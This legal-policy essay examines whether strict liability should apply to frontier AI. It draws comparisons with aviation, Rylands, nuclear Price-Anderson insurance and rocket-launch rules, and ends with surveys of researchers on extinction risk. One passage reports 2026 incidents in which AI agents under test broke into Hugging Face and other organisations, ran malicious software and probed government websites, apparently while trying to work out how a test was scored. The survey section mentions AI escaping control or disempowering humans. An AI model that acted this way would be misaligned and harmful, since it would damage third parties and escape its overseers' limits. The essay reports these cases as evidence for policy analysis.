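Aviation shows how the classification can change. The First Restatement classed flying as ultrahazardous because even a well-built and carefully flown aeroplane might come down on the people below. Today, as Shavell notes, American courts generally apply negligence when an aircraft damages something on the ground. Aircraft had become far safer and flying had become ordinary, so both conditions for strict liability had weakened. People also came to see flying as safe, but that perception has no independent weight under the doctrine. The change was less complete elsewhere. Under a treaty opened for signature in 1952 and ratified by 51 states, the operator of a foreign aircraft is liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault.

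The history of aviation liability matters for AI because strict liability applied to flying while the technology was immature, and courts relaxed it later. They didn't start with negligence and wait for everyone to agree that aeroplanes were dangerous. But a falling aeroplane is a danger anyone can understand, and people had seen aeroplanes crash.

Public attitudes could still matter in one way, through the community's sense of fairness, which Simons lists among the Third Restatement's reasons for strict liability. If most people thought it fair for AI companies to pay for accidents regardless of fault, a judge could give that some weight. But people can agree on who should pay without agreeing on how likely an accident is.

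So in the cases above, agreement was at most evidence of the danger. The claim that strict liability presupposes a consensus about risk needs support other than the wording of this doctrine.

### The common-use condition

An activity can be common because a large fraction of the community does it, like driving, or because it is pervasive even though only one company does it, like piping natural gas to homes. Courts have found many risky activities common, including operating dams, storing petroleum products, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks, although other courts have found some of them uncommon.

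Shavell thinks the condition is a mistake. He imagines one person in a town whose activity endangers the people living nearby, and supposes that strict liability would significantly reduce the accidents. If many residents take up the same activity, each is as dangerous as the first and there are more accidents in total, yet the law switches to negligence. He thinks the exemption is worse because the harm is more frequent.

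Shavell also doubts that the condition has much precedent. He found no other country that limits strict liability in this way, and he argues that the advisers to the First Restatement invented the condition, perhaps as a convenient way to limit strict liability. Boston, however, thinks the English judges who followed *Rylands* were already asking whether a use of land was ordinary or customary. Both rely partly on *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), in which water overflowed from a bathroom and damaged the stock of a dealer two floors below. Boston quotes Lord Moulton's remark that strict liability requires a "special use bringing with it increased danger to others". Shavell thinks the building's manager escaped strict liability because an ordinary bathroom isn't very dangerous, and that nothing in the case would protect a common activity that was very dangerous.

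The Third Restatement defends the condition partly by appeal to reciprocity. Drivers each impose about as much risk on others as they bear, so leaving losses where they fall is less unfair. This defence works poorly for frontier AI. A developer's AI agent might wreck a wholesaler's servers, but the wholesaler does not put the developer's servers at risk in return.

Another of Posner's defences is that if an activity is extremely common, people have probably either found it safe or learned how to make it safe. This seems a reasonable guess about cars, which had decades to become common and safer, but it is a much worse one about a technology that came into wide use within a few years, before anyone knew how to make its most capable versions reliably safe.

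The condition is still part of the law, though, and a developer would say that AI is obviously in common use. Whether this argument works depends on how the judge defines the activity. Many people write emails with a chatbot, but hardly anyone trains a frontier model. The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* would have sided with the plaintiff on this point, because he counted how many people took part in an activity, not how often it happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, likewise describes frontier developers as a small number of companies.

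Plaintiffs would find it harder to show that deployment is uncommon. A model that runs in offices, schools and homes across a state resembles the gas company's pipes, which are everywhere even though one firm operates them. A judge might therefore find that training is uncommon but deployment is common, even though deployment exposes far more people to the risk. A developer could then strengthen its defence by releasing its model more widely, which I don't think anyone who cares about preventing accidents would want.

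### Whether careful AI development is still dangerous

The other condition in section 20 has several parts, and a plaintiff would find some much easier to prove than others.

Foreseeability should be among the easier requirements to meet. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction. Those companies could hardly say that a disaster was unthinkable. They could say that the particular disaster was unthinkable, but the reservoir owners in *Rylands* could have said the same, and they were still held liable.

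The risk must also be highly significant, which is hard to judge when its probability is uncertain. The farmer's fire escapes one time in ten, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe. In Weil's example, each release has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That averages a hundred deaths per release, which surely counts as highly significant if the odds are right. If the odds are really one in a billion, the average falls to a thousandth of a death. The judge needs some reason to think the true odds are closer to one in 10,000 than to one in a billion, but doesn't need everybody to agree on a number.

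The risk must also remain when "all actors" take reasonable care, not only the developer. This might exclude much of what worries people about AI. A terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon is not taking reasonable care, so on a literal reading, a danger that exists only because of such people doesn't count. Yet the Future of Life Institute's summary uses a bioweapon as its leading example of catastrophic harm. The condition fits accidents better, such as when an AI agent causes harm that its developer tried to prevent and its user never asked for.

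In 2026, AI developers themselves had accidents of roughly this kind. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisions during misconfigured tests. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

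A judge could cite these incidents as evidence that agents exceed their permission. The incidents also undermine the idea that only release is dangerous, because the agents were still in their developers' hands. *Rylands* is a surprisingly close comparison, since each company was keeping something on its own premises and it escaped.

But section 20 covers only physical harm, which an intrusion doesn't necessarily cause. If an agent wrecks a company's servers, the company can point to damaged property. If the agent only looks around or copies files, the company probably has no good claim under section 20, though it may have one under another law. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* makes the more general point that because software is intangible, it is often hard to prove that it led to the kind of real-world harm that strict liability covers. A break-in at a hospital or a power station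 could quickly cause physical harm, so the 2026 incidents may be near misses, meaning limited harms from failures that could have ended in catastrophe. They are still weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than of ordinary security risk.

The incidents also leave open whether reasonable care would have been enough. If Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, a judge who followed Posner would probably compare the mistake to the broken lid on the tank car, since somebody was careless and negligence law can deal with that. A plaintiff could reply that two of the world's leading AI companies, which had strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, both lost control of agents within a few months. Perhaps both were careless, or perhaps nobody is yet good at containing these agents, just as nobody in 1822 was good at steering a balloon. Seeing whether break-ins continue after developers fix the obvious mistakes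 would be one way to tell.

Another argument for strict liability is that negligence can be hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove it when the relevant decisions were made inside a few laboratories. In a 1972 case, a court in Washington state imposed strict liability for transporting gasoline after an explosion that may have destroyed the evidence of negligence. Simons finds this argument weak because courts can deal with missing evidence by inferring negligence from the accident or making the defendant disprove it, while still considering evidence that the defendant was careful. The law professor Anat Lior made a similar point to Axios, saying that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data.

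Even a plaintiff who met both conditions might not benefit. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, its keeper isn't strictly liable for the injuries of a careful driver who runs into it. An AI developer might likewise be strictly liable for a model that attacks a water plant but not for one that gives bad medical advice. The Third Restatement also excludes people who approach the dangerous activity for some benefit. That rule wouldn't affect the wholesaler in the earlier example, but the shopkeeper who chose to use the agent might have to prove negligence.

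Most of what can be said about how courts will resolve these questions is still prediction. By mid-August 2026, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, but such requests are far short of a ruling on strict liability. OpenAI also faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to harm, including deaths. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could cover many of the claims. Calo expects plaintiffs to have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, though he thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

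### Declaring the danger by statute

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as abnormally dangerous if persuaded of the danger. He doesn't expect this to happen by default, and Boston's record of failed claims suggests he is right. As an alternative, he proposes that state legislatures tell courts to apply strict liability to specified AI harms.

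The Future of Life Institute's model bill, by Tsalidis, would declare that the development, training and release of a frontier model are together an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges would no longer have to decide whether reasonable care makes frontier AI safe or whether a popular chatbot is in common use. The bill's definition of a frontier developer requires, among other things, that it has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that each state could change.

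The declaration may go further than the institute intends. The institute's summary describes frontier AI development as ultrahazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm, but the bill declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" without that limit. The bill also preserves victims' existing common-law claims. The wholesaler, whose loss is too small for a claim under the bill, might instead sue under common law and cite the declaration as proof that strict liability applies. A legislature would need to rewrite the declaration to confine strict liability to catastrophes.

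Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, proposes instead that legislatures treat creating and operating an AI system as abnormally dangerous if the system is highly capable, highly general and highly autonomous. Everyone responsible for the system would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, not just for catastrophes, and each could have to pay the full damages. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop activities that endangered the public.

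A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system qualified for a safe harbour. Systems would qualify if they were weak, narrow or passive, or if their training used relatively little computing power. Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and would set the safe-harbour threshold at most a tenth of that, which is no higher than the figure in the model bill. A powerful system could also qualify if the developer showed that it was safe, secure and controllable. For most of these exemptions, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to an agency or an accredited auditor.

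Aguirre's proposal changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In an ordinary lawsuit over an abnormally dangerous activity, the plaintiff must convince a judge that AI development is highly risky even when done carefully, so expert disagreement tends to help the developer. Under the proposal, the developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system must convince an agency or auditor that the risk is negligible. If experts can't agree that the system is controllable, the safety case probably fails and strict liability applies.

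Aguirre hopes that companies would respond by not building such systems until they could make them safe. An obvious objection is that the plan might stop or delay systems that would have turned out to be safe and useful. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against the broader idea of strict liability for all AI harms, which it calls a "siren song". Neither Aguirre nor Tsalidis goes that far. Aguirre's strict regime would exclude self-driving cars, for example, because they are autonomous but narrow.

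## How nuclear accidents are covered

If a legislature declared frontier AI abnormally dangerous, it would be deciding who pays for a disaster before one had happened. Congress did something similar for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act became law in September 1957, three months before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up, when nobody could say how likely a serious reactor accident was.

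### What was known in 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but they held back because they could not buy enough insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a review of the law for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that a major accident seemed unlikely, but claims from one could exceed all the insurance then available, leaving the companies to pay the rest.

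While the bill was pending, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, assigned the study to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its report number, estimated that the worst possible accident at a typical reactor in a typical place could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. Time magazine later judged that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

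The probability was much harder to estimate. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the NRC's historian, describes how the AEC polled experts and settled on odds of around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

At annual odds of one in a million for a worst-case accident, the expected property damage was $7,000 per reactor per year, which any utility could easily have paid. Insurers would still offer only $60 million of cover, less than 1 per cent of the worst case, because they had no record of accidents to price from, they had very few reactors to spread the risk over, and a single loss could have ruined them.

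Under the new law, each plant had to carry the $60 million of private insurance, and the federal government would pay the next $500 million. The law capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage estimated in WASH-740. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, Congress wanted to make sure that victims would have a fund to claim from, and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping companies out of the industry.

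The 1957 Act settled how much victims could collect and who would pay them, but left the liability standard to the states. In many states, a victim might still have had to prove negligence.

### From a federal guarantee to an industry pool

Nuclear officials wanted a less frightening study than WASH-740, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update it. Reactors had become larger since 1957, so the new results were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the updated worst case as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage.

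The AEC hoped that a low accident probability would make these numbers less alarming. One contractor, with very little operating data, could show only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a thousand reactors could have had two accidents a year. Another estimate, which combined judgement with data on equipment failures, put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. Wellock notes that even the most pessimistic of these figures implied about one accident for a reactor that had been running since the age of the dinosaurs. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

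In 1966, Congress changed the liability standard for the worst nuclear accidents. An NRC explainer says that having to prove negligence could be one of the main obstacles to a victim's compensation, and describes the new scheme as "essentially no-fault". If regulators declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires a severe release of radiation, the plant's owner waives most of its usual legal defences. A victim then has to show an injury or damaged property, the amount of the loss, and that the released radiation caused it.

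For severe accidents, this is effectively strict liability. Congress adopted it when the government's own estimates of the probability differed by a factor of at least 200,000, which counts against the argument that strict liability has to wait until experts agree about the risk. However, the companies kept the liability cap and the federal guarantee in return.

The experts' disagreements got worse after 1966. That year, AEC advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building, which they had counted on to keep radiation in. The case for reactor safety now depended on showing that a meltdown was extremely improbable. One worry was that the emergency shutdown system would fail after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of water supply. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion.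 Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to calculate the risk properly. His team used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause a disaster. Suppose cooling fails only if a pump and its backup both fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a fire in a shared cable that would disable both pumps, the true chance is about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the fire. An analyst who overlooks the cable underestimates the risk by a factor of 11, even with excellent data on the pumps.

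Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. AEC leaders had expected it to confirm accident odds of about one in a million and supersede WASH-740. It found that most accidents would have limited consequences, but the draft put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000. Most of the danger came from small leaks, human error and shared causes like the cable fire, rather than the dramatic failures regulators had planned for.

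On the last day of 1975, Congress began to move the risk from taxpayers to the industry. If an accident cost more than the plant's own insurance would cover, every owner of a large reactor would pay a share of the excess, up to $5 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. An ordinary insurer has to estimate the odds of an accident to set a price, but a retrospective pool needs no estimate because its members agree to share whatever loss occurs, up to a fixed amount. This suited nuclear accidents, whose risk WASH-1400 had only begun to measure.

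The overall cap initially remained at $560 million, so each dollar from the pool replaced a dollar of federal money. In November 1982 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million came to $400 million, and private insurance supplied the other $160 million, which ended the federal guarantee for large reactors. But inflation had reduced the real value of the compensation available to victims. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars when Congress chose it, but only $1.5 billion by 1982.

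Critics meanwhile attacked WASH-1400. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised its method but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" hid the uncertainty. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, another of Wellock's histories, the agency disavowed the summary, and for two months this kind of risk assessment seemed to be finished. Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The causes were a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as major contributors to the danger.

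The public and experts also disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear power. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, drew on surveys from the 1970s that asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, members of a business and service club ranked it eighth, and specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The groups were small, with only 15 specialists, so the exact ranks deserve little weight.

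The specialists' rankings mostly followed the number of people each activity killed per year. The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of any activity on the list, but ranked it first because they thought a bad year could be catastrophic. More data on normal operation would not have settled that disagreement, because the two groups' concern was about a bad year.

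Price-Anderson was about 20 years old when Slovic and his colleagues measured the gap between experts and the public, and Congress has renewed the Act several times since without the two groups converging. Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, with adjustments for inflation. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reported that the NRC recommended an extension of only ten years in 2021, mainly because new reactor designs were on the way. Congress chose 40 years, so the government can bring new reactors into the system until the end of 2065.

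### A $20 billion accident today

The plant owner's insurance covers anyone who is legally liable for a nuclear accident, so victims do not have to work out whether the owner, the builder or a supplier was responsible. In a stricter version of this idea, which nuclear lawyers call exclusive liability or channelling, one party bears all liability for an accident. American law leaves other companies legally liable but makes the owner's insurance pay, so the effect on victims is much the same.

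The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers of money. For an accident at one large reactor that did $20 billion of damage to the public, they would work like this:

| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| About $158 million from each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
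| 5 per cent surcharge on those payments | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Whatever Congress decides | up to $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

The first three rows make up the liability cap. Victims have no legal claim on the industry for the last $3.7 billion. Congress has committed to considering further help, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) counts 94 reactors instead of 95, which lowers the cap to $16.1 billion and leaves $3.9 billion for Congress to consider. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) also counts 94 licensed reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) identifies the 95th as a retired reactor at San Onofre in California that was still paying into the pool.

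The pool would take nearly seven years to pay out in full, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, which limits the pool to raising about $2.3 billion annually. Victims could receive at most about $2.8 billion of their $20 billion in the first year, unless Congress stepped in. Once payments passed 15 per cent of the pool, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for deciding whose claims came first.

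The company that had the accident would pay very little of the bill. If it owned only one reactor, its share would be $166 million, or less than 1 per cent of the damage, and its competitors would pay $15.6 billion. Shavell's analysis of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause applies here too, except that a statute sets the limit rather than the company's assets. Even a large utility that could afford to pay several billion dollars would not have to do so under the statute.

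The pool also depends on the industry's size and the kind of reactors it builds. Each reactor that leaves the pool reduces potential compensation by $166 million, and the number in operation fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. A similar system for AI would have far fewer companies to share the loss.

Small reactors pose a different problem, because only reactors of at least 100 megawatts belong to the pool. Congress used a reactor's size as a proxy for its danger when nobody was planning to build power stations out of several small reactors. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so its owner would owe at most $166 million after someone else's accident instead of $996 million. A plant with six of the company NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing, although its total output would be several times the threshold. It would need only a single insurance policy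 of up to $74 million, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to the old limit of $560 million. The NRC approved NuScale's design in May 2025 and has been studying whether to require more coverage for small reactors.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island came closest. Insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, who later returned several thousand unspent dollars. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. A class action for economic losses followed, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003.

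Insurers paid about $71 million in all. The Congressional Research Service describes the whole sum as damage payments, but Arceneaux and colleagues split it into $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses such as legal defence. The first layer was $140 million according to the NRC's background paper and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues, so the payments used about half of it either way.

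The Three Mile Island accident shows that the system can pay modest claims quickly, but it did not test the no-fault rule. In July 1979, two advocacy groups petitioned the NRC on behalf of residents to declare the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The commission decided in 1980 that the accident did not qualify, and it responded to the petition in a letter to one of the groups 21 years after the filing (NRC 2000). Regulators have never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence at an American reactor, so no victim has yet benefited from the no-fault rule. Even under that rule, a victim would have to prove that radiation caused the injury, which is especially hard for a cancer that appears decades later and has other possible causes.

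Fukushima would have put much more strain on the American system. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to radioactive releases from three reactors at the Japanese plant. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public. Arceneaux and colleagues put total damages above $200 billion, which seems to include cleanup costs. The cap for a similar accident at a three-reactor American site would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release would draw on the pool separately. That would leave more than $42 billion of the lower estimate for Congress to consider.

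Even the $47.8 billion might be hard to collect. The annual limit of $24.7 million applies to each accident, so three accidents at once could cost every owner about $74 million per reactor per year. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the finances of selected owners and found that some might be unable to pay if annual charges exceeded $50 million.

In some models of American accidents, the damage also far exceeds the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates that plant owners had submitted when they renewed their licences. For the most extreme accidents, the estimated damage outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The cap for one reactor is more than twice the lowest estimate but less than a third of the highest.

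### Is the cap fair, and is it a subsidy?

In the 1970s, people living near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina challenged the $560 million liability cap in court. A federal trial judge agreed with them that the amount bore no rational relation to the possible losses and that limiting liability encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

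Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion accepted that any cap Congress picked would be somewhat arbitrary, but found it a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors. He concluded that victims had received a reasonable substitute for their ordinary right to sue, since they would have a guaranteed fund and Congress had promised to do whatever was necessary after a disaster that exceeded the cap. The Court also relied on the extremely remote chance of such a disaster. The NRC later disavowed the summary of the best-known study of that chance, and nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. Claims from the accident stayed far below the cap, which was consistent with the Court's prediction.

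Burger answered the argument about carelessness by saying that the cap didn't weaken the licensing rules, and that a utility would itself be one of the biggest losers from an accident. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, or 23 times what insurers paid to the public, which supports his second point. A utility therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if it owes the neighbours nothing. It has less reason to take precautions that would only protect people from radiation after the reactor had failed, such as a stronger containment building.

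Critics still describe the cap as a subsidy, because nuclear companies don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Analysts usually estimate its value by multiplying the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap by the average amount of the excess. If that excess is $100 billion and the odds are one in a million per reactor per year, the subsidy is worth $100,000 per reactor per year. At WASH-1400's odds of one in 17,000, it is worth $5.9 million. The second estimate is too high, since WASH-1400's figure covered accidents of every size, but the result depends heavily on a probability that experts have argued about since 1957.

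Published estimates vary almost as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year after the 1988 amendments. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) put it at $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

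The estimated chance of serious reactor damage has not obviously fallen. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5 per cent chance of damage to a reactor core over ten years. If that covers the whole American fleet, as seems likely, it equals about one in 19,000 per reactor per year, close to the estimate in the draft of WASH-1400. The chance of a large radioactive release is lower because containment usually works.

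None of these calculations measures how much the industry would pay to keep the cap. Reactor owners and suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they probably wouldn't take part without some limit on liability. That would be a strange position if the cap were worth only $600,000 a year, since the business sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity per reactor. They may have been bargaining. But a company can reasonably fear bankruptcy more than its average cost would suggest, especially if it doubts the estimated odds of an accident, and no insurer has offered to cover the risk at the price the economists calculate.

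### Insurers and competitors as inspectors

If owners pay for each other's accidents, each has a reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. It grades each plant and keeps the grades confidential, but shares them with the chief executives of its member companies.

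In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the most detailed account of the institute, Joseph Rees argued that this peer pressure helped change how utilities ran their reactors. The title refers to the industry's fear that another accident at any plant could shut them all down. That fear probably mattered more than the retrospective premiums, which were only $5 million per reactor when the institute began.

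Rees also describes a case where peer pressure failed. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's complaints to the company's board helped force out senior managers only after the shutdown. Rees concluded that the industry's self-policing worked partly because a government regulator had the power to close plants.

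American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all nuclear liability policies, also sends engineers to inspect plants for problems that could lead to claims. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants themselves and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required owners to insure against the cost of stabilising and decontaminating a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

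Liability premiums alone are too small to have much effect on safety. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million of cover. Even if an insurer doubled that, the owner would still lose far more from a damaged reactor. The premium is also a poor guide to the odds of disaster, because it has to cover small claims, expenses and a margin for what the insurers don't know, and they return part of it to the industry when claims are low. If the insurers paid out only on full $500 million losses, they would break even with one such loss every 333 years at each site, and American plants have never had one.

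It is hard to tell how much any of this prevented accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, as one would expect if the inspections helped. But over the same period the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and utilities had a strong financial incentive to keep their reactors running. No group of American reactors operated without the institute or the insurers, so there is no comparison group. The Peach Bottom case does suggest that private monitoring would have done less on its own.

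### Other countries

Price-Anderson influenced two international agreements, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable, and unlike American law they generally prevent victims from suing anyone else. They also require the operator to hold insurance or some other financial security. Countries can choose very different amounts, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table shows for large power reactors:

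| Country | Operator's maximum liability | Security the operator must hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $15.35 billion, plus surcharge | The same, mostly through the pool |
| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion |
| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion |
| United Kingdom | €1.1 billion in 2026, €1.2 billion from 2027 | The same |
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion |
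| China | ¥300 million (yuan) | ¥300 million (yuan) |

The agency last updated the Chinese entry in 2011. Governments often add public money above these amounts. A third agreement, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, came into force in 2015 and provides an additional international fund. The fund is worth well under a billion dollars and would cover very little of the damage from an accident like Fukushima.

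A company with unlimited liability can still pay only what it has, so removing a cap may achieve little when losses are larger than that, as Japan's experience shows. Fukushima's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had financial security equal to no more than about 2 per cent of the $90 billion in damages, and could not have paid the rest from its own resources. The Japanese government gave the company money to compensate victims and took a controlling stake in 2012.

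Fukushima's victims still had a legal claim for all their losses, which Americans in the same position would not have had. The company's shareholders lost most of their investment. But the state had to provide the money, much as Congress might in the United States, so its willingness to pay mattered to victims at least as much as the strict liability rule.

### Rocket launches

The United States has different rules for rocket launches, which in rare cases could drop debris on a city. Since 1988, launch companies have had to insure against claims from the public or show that they can pay them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount separately for each licence.

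The FAA's regulations base that amount on probability. A company must cover any harm to the general public that has at least a one in 10 million chance of happening, and any damage to government property that has at least a one in 100,000 chance. The agency calls the resulting figure the maximum probable loss. By law, it can't require more than $500 million of insurance for the public's claims, or more than the world insurance market offers at a reasonable price.

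Suppose the FAA calculates that a launch has a one in 10 million chance of causing at least $80 million in damage, and the company buys $80 million of insurance. If a falling rocket then caused $400 million in damage, the insurer would pay the first $80 million. Under the 1988 law, the government would pay the other $320 million if Congress approved the money. The government would pay up to $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, and the launch company would be responsible for anything above that.

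A nuclear plant's owner, by contrast, has to buy as much liability insurance as the market will sell, however unlikely an accident is. The launch system requires less insurance for rockets that are safer or fly over the open sea, which gives companies a reason to reduce the danger. It also spares them from paying for insurance they will almost certainly never use.

The disadvantage is that a government agency has to calculate very small probabilities and get them roughly right. The FAA has a record of rocket failures to work from, and it can model where the pieces would land and how many people live there. If it still underestimates the danger, the company buys too little insurance and taxpayers cover the difference. The AEC could not have run such a system in the 1960s, when one of its estimates allowed for a major accident every 500 years of operation and another put the odds at less than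 one in 100 million.

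## What experts and the public believe about catastrophic AI risk

Congress legislated on nuclear power even though experts and the public disagreed about it. Abungu and colleagues deny that the two groups agree about AI, but whether they do depends on the question. They could agree or disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is, how bad it would be, what would cause it, and what anyone should do about it.

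People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the others. Two researchers might both believe that AI could kill a million people, but one puts the odds at one in five and expects a system to escape its developer's control, while the other puts them at one in a thousand and expects a terrorist to misuse it. Both might still want developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, but disagree over whether a developer that ran the tests should pay for a disaster.

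### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has the longest series of measurements, having surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received that version, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. Across four differently worded questions, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

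AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more.

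Most of the researchers who answered think the risk is real, but they disagree widely about how large it is. The question also covers more than mass death, so someone who expects AI systems to take over and leave people alive but powerless could give a high estimate without expecting anyone to be killed.

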